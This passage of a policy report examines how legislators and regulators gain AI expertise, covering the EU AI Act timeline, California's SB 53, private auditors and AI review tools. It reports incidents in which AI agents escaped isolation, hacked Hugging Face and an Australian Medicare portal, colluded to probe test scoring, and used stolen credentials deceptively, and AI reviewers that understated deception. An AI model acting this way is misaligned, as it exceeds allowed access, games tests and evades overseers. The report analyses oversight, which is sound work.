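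Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries another way to protect its board from commercial pressure. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the five original trustees until he left in 2024, so the same specialist has now helped oversee two of the leading developers.

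The trust's choices for the board have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. They know how to run technology companies, but neither is known for work on AI safety. The trust chooses directors but doesn't approve models, so it can influence a launch only indirectly. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change its rules without the trustees' consent. No public record shows the trust changing a decision about a model, so it is hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

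### Technical advice for legislatures

The US Congress created its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and closed it in 1995 to save money. Near the end, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. Its reports set out several policy options without recommending one, which helped it stay on good terms with both parties.

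OTA published about 750 reports, or around 35 a year. With a staff of 140, it spent an average of about four years of staff time on each report, although the 750 include many short papers and OTA also used contractors. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years, and members of Congress complained that some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform.

Slow reports were good enough for questions that didn't change much. In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The report was still useful by then, and the law would probably not have come much sooner if OTA had finished in half the time.

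GAO has taken over part of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from about 50 people to more than 100. The team writes full assessments and two-page summaries. It published a summary on generative AI in June 2023, a little over six months after ChatGPT came out, and a full assessment a year later, in June 2024. A two-page summary can help a committee prepare for a hearing, but it is too short to teach anyone how to judge a safety test.

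The British Parliament has had a much smaller office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It is best known for its four-page briefings. PhD students on placements of about three months write many of these, with help from the office's permanent advisers and comments from outside specialists. With that support, a newcomer to Parliament can evidently produce useful work in three months. But the students already know how to read research, and summarizing what specialists think is easier than judging what a company claims.

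Fellowships bring specialists into legislators' offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, usually for a year, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. By the earlier calculation for secondments, a one-year posting is on average nearly 90% as useful as one of the best length if knowledge has a half-life of one year, but only about two thirds as useful if the half-life is five years. So short fellowships suit AI better than most subjects, provided that a new fellow replaces each one who leaves.

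Outside funders, who often have views about AI, pay for many of these fellows in Congress. In 2023, technology companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google funded a group of AI fellows through the association. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, funded others through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Federal judges absorbed the outlook of the economists who taught them. The fellows may all have been fair, but an office with only one AI specialist has nobody who would notice if something similar happened.

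### What legislators know

No survey seems to have tested a representative group of legislators on AI. The email experiment on American state legislators measured only attention, and the famous blunders in congressional hearings mostly concern older technology, such as phones and social media.

The aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance is a closer parallel to AI than those hearings. Rusbridger recalls that most British and American lawmakers did not really understand bulk data collection or what metadata (such as who called whom, and when) can reveal. The people who understood it worked inside the intelligence agencies. Secrecy was at least part of the reason, so ordinary technology briefings would have helped only a little. Legislators who oversee AI companies have a similar problem with unreleased models.

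### How long the EU's AI Act took

The AI Act provides a dated record of legislators responding to a technology that changed while they were writing the law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| Late 2021 | Drafts by national governments, meeting in the EU Council, first mention general-purpose AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
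| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position, which covers general-purpose AI |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament and the Council approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
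| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | New start dates for the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027 |

Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the 2021 proposal dealt only with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. This looks like a failure to understand where AI was going. Almost a year earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions without special training for each task.

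Some officials had noticed the mistake before ChatGPT made the subject urgent for politicians, so ChatGPT gets too much credit for correcting it. The Council's negotiators were already drafting rules for general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release, and they adopted their position only six days after it.

One way to separate slow learning from slow politics is to divide up the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement.

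| Stage | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament writes duties for these models | 196 | 15% |
| Parliament, governments and the Commission bargain | 178 | 13% |
| Lawyers finish the text, and both institutions approve and publish it | 236 | 18% |
| Companies and regulators prepare | 731 | 55% |

Parliament had written rules for these models within about six months, so learning about them can't have taken longer than that. More than half of the delay was a transition period that legislators chose. Even if every member of Parliament had been an expert in AI in November 2022, enforcement might still have started in 2026.

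The division is less clear than the table suggests, because people also learned during the later stages. Negotiators added the compute threshold to the text late in the bargaining. The transition gave the AI Office time to hire and independent experts time to draft the code of practice, which they finished in July 2025, about two months late.

The bargaining was also partly about facts. In the final weeks of 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models underlying products like ChatGPT, and AI companies lobbied to keep those models out of the law. They argued that strict rules would hold back European developers. Negotiators who can't judge such a claim may compromise on it as they would on any other demand, which makes their lack of understanding look like ordinary bargaining.

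Legislators could have reduced the need for future bargaining. According to Verfassungsblog, Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses without a new law. The Commission had proposed a narrower power to add uses within areas already on the list, and the final act stayed close to that. The broader power would have made the law faster to update but weakened democratic control somewhat, although Parliament or the Council could still have blocked a change.

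The high-risk rules were later postponed, partly because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. This was a delay in knowledge, but among specialists rather than legislators. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and in July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms asked for a two-year pause. The postponement delayed the main group of rules by 16 months and the rules for AI inside regulated products by 12. Better-informed legislators might have chosen more realistic dates in 2024, but they could not have made the standards arrive sooner.

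### Congress after three years of briefings

American legislators have also had time to learn about AI. Senators held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023, and a House task force published 89 recommendations in December 2024. Two years later, Congress still had no general law for frontier models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a government that relies on laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used to block Mythos and Fable. The government lifted those restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

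Several states, including California with SB 53, have passed laws on frontier AI even though state legislators generally have fewer advisers than Congress, so ignorance doesn't explain this very well. The disagreement in Washington is largely about who should regulate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA, the industry organization that polices American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

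Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under SEC supervision, and that AI has no equivalent of either. A revived OTA could explain to members what such an agency would need to test and how many specialists it would need to hire. Members would still have to decide whether to create one, and companies with a lot of money to spend on lobbying would object.

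## Relying on company disclosures, outside auditors and AI tools

Congress has not created an expert agency for AI, but a government without one can still use outside expertise. It can order developers to report what they know about their models, let private specialists check those reports, or have an AI system read them. These arrangements reduce how much overseers have to learn themselves. But an overseer who knows very little may not notice that a developer has left something out or that an auditor has been too lenient with a client.

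### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on developers to explain the risks of their own models. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the main duties. Developers must publish a framework that describes which capability thresholds they consider dangerous, what precautions they take and how they make decisions internally. They must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not lie about these risks or how they manage them.

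Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out before the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check that evidence, and legislators can use it to write better laws later.

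So far, California has mostly trusted AI developers' disclosures rather than verifying them. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so developers can describe their tests in ways that can't be compared. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the objection is fair. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects when they report a problem.

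The Carnegie report is mainly a guide to implementing the law and doesn't measure whether California's officials have learned anything from the disclosures. It says the state still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

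### Incidents that developers did not have to report

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect, and California decided that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A model that evades its developer's safeguards can also count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but only if the evasion shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

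OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. Its proposal is fairly narrow, since it covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information.

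California's legislators had already considered broader rules in SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, so ignorance alone does not explain the gap in the law.

When a developer has to file a report, it can be brief. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Outsiders can't easily check these reports because the law, in the text published by the law firm Sidley, exempts them from public records requests. The state therefore needs someone who can read a short description of an unfamiliar failure and know what to ask next.

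The EU's deadlines are similar. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but would not say when the report arrived.

A developer can't report an incident it has missed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff cleaned up the affected system after finding that agents had escaped, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing.

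### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released in parliament to reconstruct who knew what. The dates below are in Australian time.

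| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the three-month delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. Its security team found the breach only while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Most of the remaining delay came from the company's decision to wait. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared its early findings sooner.

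The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until a week later. The country's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office both took nine days to hear about the breach.

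Better-trained officials could have saved only a few days. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 15 days of recording the breach, Australia would have heard about it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did but still 69 days after the breach. Requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents closely could have saved far more time. That is a good reason to take the company's proposal for SB 53 seriously. Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

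### Demanding answers and watching tests

Oversight bodies may need more than voluntary requests to get information from AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to Fortune.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

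The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't have to decide how safe a model should be. It can compare a company's public statements with its documents. Published safety frameworks make that comparison easier. But the agency still has to know which records to request, and someone has to recognize the important page among the thousands that lawyers may send.

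A regulator can also learn by watching a company test its product. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try something new under supervision for a limited time, are partly meant for this. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that sandboxes may improve regulators' ability to assess risk, but that there is little research on whether they work. The studies it cites mostly found that financial start-ups attracted more investment after a country opened a sandbox, which doesn't show that its regulators learned much. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and help only a few firms, and participation is voluntary.

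### The case for private auditors

Private specialists can check what companies disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors, both nonprofit and commercial, get confidential access to developers' models, records and staff. The auditors would publish their conclusions but keep trade secrets private, as financial auditors do. Governments would then not have to supply all the expertise and agility themselves.

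Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Such audits would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each audit should list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when any of them no longer holds. An overseer could then know that an old audit no longer applied without following every update to a model.

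Private auditors could plausibly adapt faster than most governments because they can pay more, hire from any country and replace a test without consulting anyone. But the paper offers a plan rather than evidence that this happens, and many of its authors work for organizations that assess AI and could benefit from demand for audits. UK AISI, a government body, has also found weaknesses in the newest models. Private testers have difficulties too. Kinniment and colleagues report that AI's abilities are becoming harder to measure.

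California has started to build such a system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes laws that create independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the state must set the criteria for these organizations by May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory audits and on placing auditors inside companies. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

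### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The best recent example of a fast outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the week they studied. The EU's AI Office had sent its first formal requests to developers only two days earlier.

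The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a shared message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Anyone trying to prevent another attack needs to know this, but few oversight bodies have staff who could have worked it out from the agents' logs in a few weeks.

The investigation was also narrow. According to the opening statement reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also redact the report,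 though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which gave it one less reason to please the company. But it still needed OpenAI's permission to get access, and would need it again for any future investigation. Its ordinary evaluations have similar limits. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. The same summary appears in Anthropic's safety report, where a hurried board member could easily mistake it for approval.

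The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, says assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Aviation is a good precedent for access, but it also shows the risk of a regulator relying too much on a manufacturer's experts.

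### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let banks hold less capital against securities that agencies such as Moody's rated highly, in effect using the agencies' judgment instead of their own. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they didn't like the result.

Moody's was a well-funded private specialist, but it failed to keep up with the mortgage securities it rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities with that rating were later downgraded. Moody's did not develop a model specifically for the combined risks of subprime mortgage securities until late that year, after it had rated nearly 19,000 of them.

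Who pays for an assessment can affect its result, even for products simpler than AI. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied American corporate bonds in the 1970s, when Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's did. During those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

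The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

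The US transportation department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and important FAA staff didn't learn of the change. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency. Too little of Boeing's technical knowledge reached the people who were supposed to challenge the company.

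An AI regulator that let developers certify their own models would run the same risk, especially if a model changed after the main tests. A regulator that relied on auditors that developers chose and paid would be more like the regulators that trusted credit ratings.

### How much an overseer must know to judge an auditor

An overseer needs little technical knowledge to check an auditor's independence. It can ask the background questions that Goldman's juror would ask about a witness, and it should also ask whether the developer could edit the auditor's report. METR publishes much of this information.

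An overseer can also change the auditor's incentives. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

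Measuring smoke is much easier than assessing a frontier model, though, and Gujarat had hundreds of factories. If an overseer repeats a random share q of audits, and an auditor has filed n false reports, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

assuming that a repeated audit always exposes a false report. Repeating a tenth of the audits gives a 65% chance of catching an auditor who has filed ten false reports, but only a 34% chance for one who has filed four. With so few frontier models, the overseer would have to repeat about half of the audits to have a 94% chance of catching four false reports. It would need its own testers, or a second group of auditors, to do that.

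Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to audit the auditors, similar to the American board that inspects accounting firms. It could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Current audits reach the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. The scale would help a board member who can't assess the methods see that no current audit can rule out serious deception by a company.

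But the overseer needs technical knowledge to decide whether an omission matters. METR's investigators disclosed that they could not run the main model involved in the attack, but an overseer has to understand why that makes it harder to find out what caused the agents' behavior. The government would also have to approve the new body's standards, and an official who can't judge them would probably accept whatever the industry proposes.

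### AI tools for reading and learning

Overseers could also use AI to compare safety reports, search companies' documents and explain unfamiliar terms. Unlike a training course, an AI tool can improve about as fast as the models under review.

Regulators have produced few measurements of how well AI tools perform. In 2024, Australia's corporate regulator had its staff and a language model, Llama 2, summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries scored the staff's at 81% and the model's at 47%. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform, but any overseer could cheaply repeat the comparison with a new model and real safety reports.

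The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. During an earlier pilot, one FDA official said AI could do in minutes some review tasks that used to take three days. CNN reported in July 2025 that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies. These accounts don't show whether the assistant made drug reviews better or worse. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT is stronger evidence that officials can use such tools sensibly.

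AI tutors have had mixed results with students, and the trials did not include officials. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use of an AI tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains in Tennessee middle schools, similar to those from the same program without AI, and students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

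A busy legislator with an optional tutor would probably behave more like the students in Tennessee than those in Sierra Leone, whose teachers led the sessions. Some tools may also do work that users would have learned from doing themselves. An official who reads only an AI summary of each safety report saves hours but may never learn to notice what is missing from a report.

### When the company under review supplies the tool

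Three people could not have read all the agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack in six days, so METR's team had AI models do much of the reading. This work used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's list prices, and OpenAI covered the cost. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then a year later the same reading would cost about $31,000, which even a small regulator could afford. However, future incidents may produce much longer logs.

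The team relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The model that analyzed this episode did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, another AI reviewer suggested that the first reviewer might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators found no evidence that either reviewer had understated the deception on purpose, but both had been too charitable.

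They caught the mistake because they understood the logs well enough to disagree with the AI. A less expert overseer might have accepted both analyses and taken the second as confirmation of the first. If two AI reviewers each miss a fifth of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of those problems. If the reviewers come from the same developer and make the same mistakes, both could miss close to 20%.

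Relying on a developer's tool has other risks even if the developer is honest. The developer could learn what an overseer is investigating from the overseer's questions, unless the contract or the technical setup keeps them private. It could also change the model or withdraw access during an investigation. The FDA's use of Anthropic's Claude for its Elsa assistant created no conflict of interest, because Anthropic doesn't make drugs, but the EU's AI Office would have one if it used Claude to assess Anthropic's answers.

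An overseer can reduce these risks by using models from several developers and running at least one downloadable model on its own computers. It can also add a few documents with known problems to each batch and count how many the tool finds. Subject experts have to choose those problems and update them as AI changes. They should also read a random sample of the original documents, including some that the tool marked as harmless.
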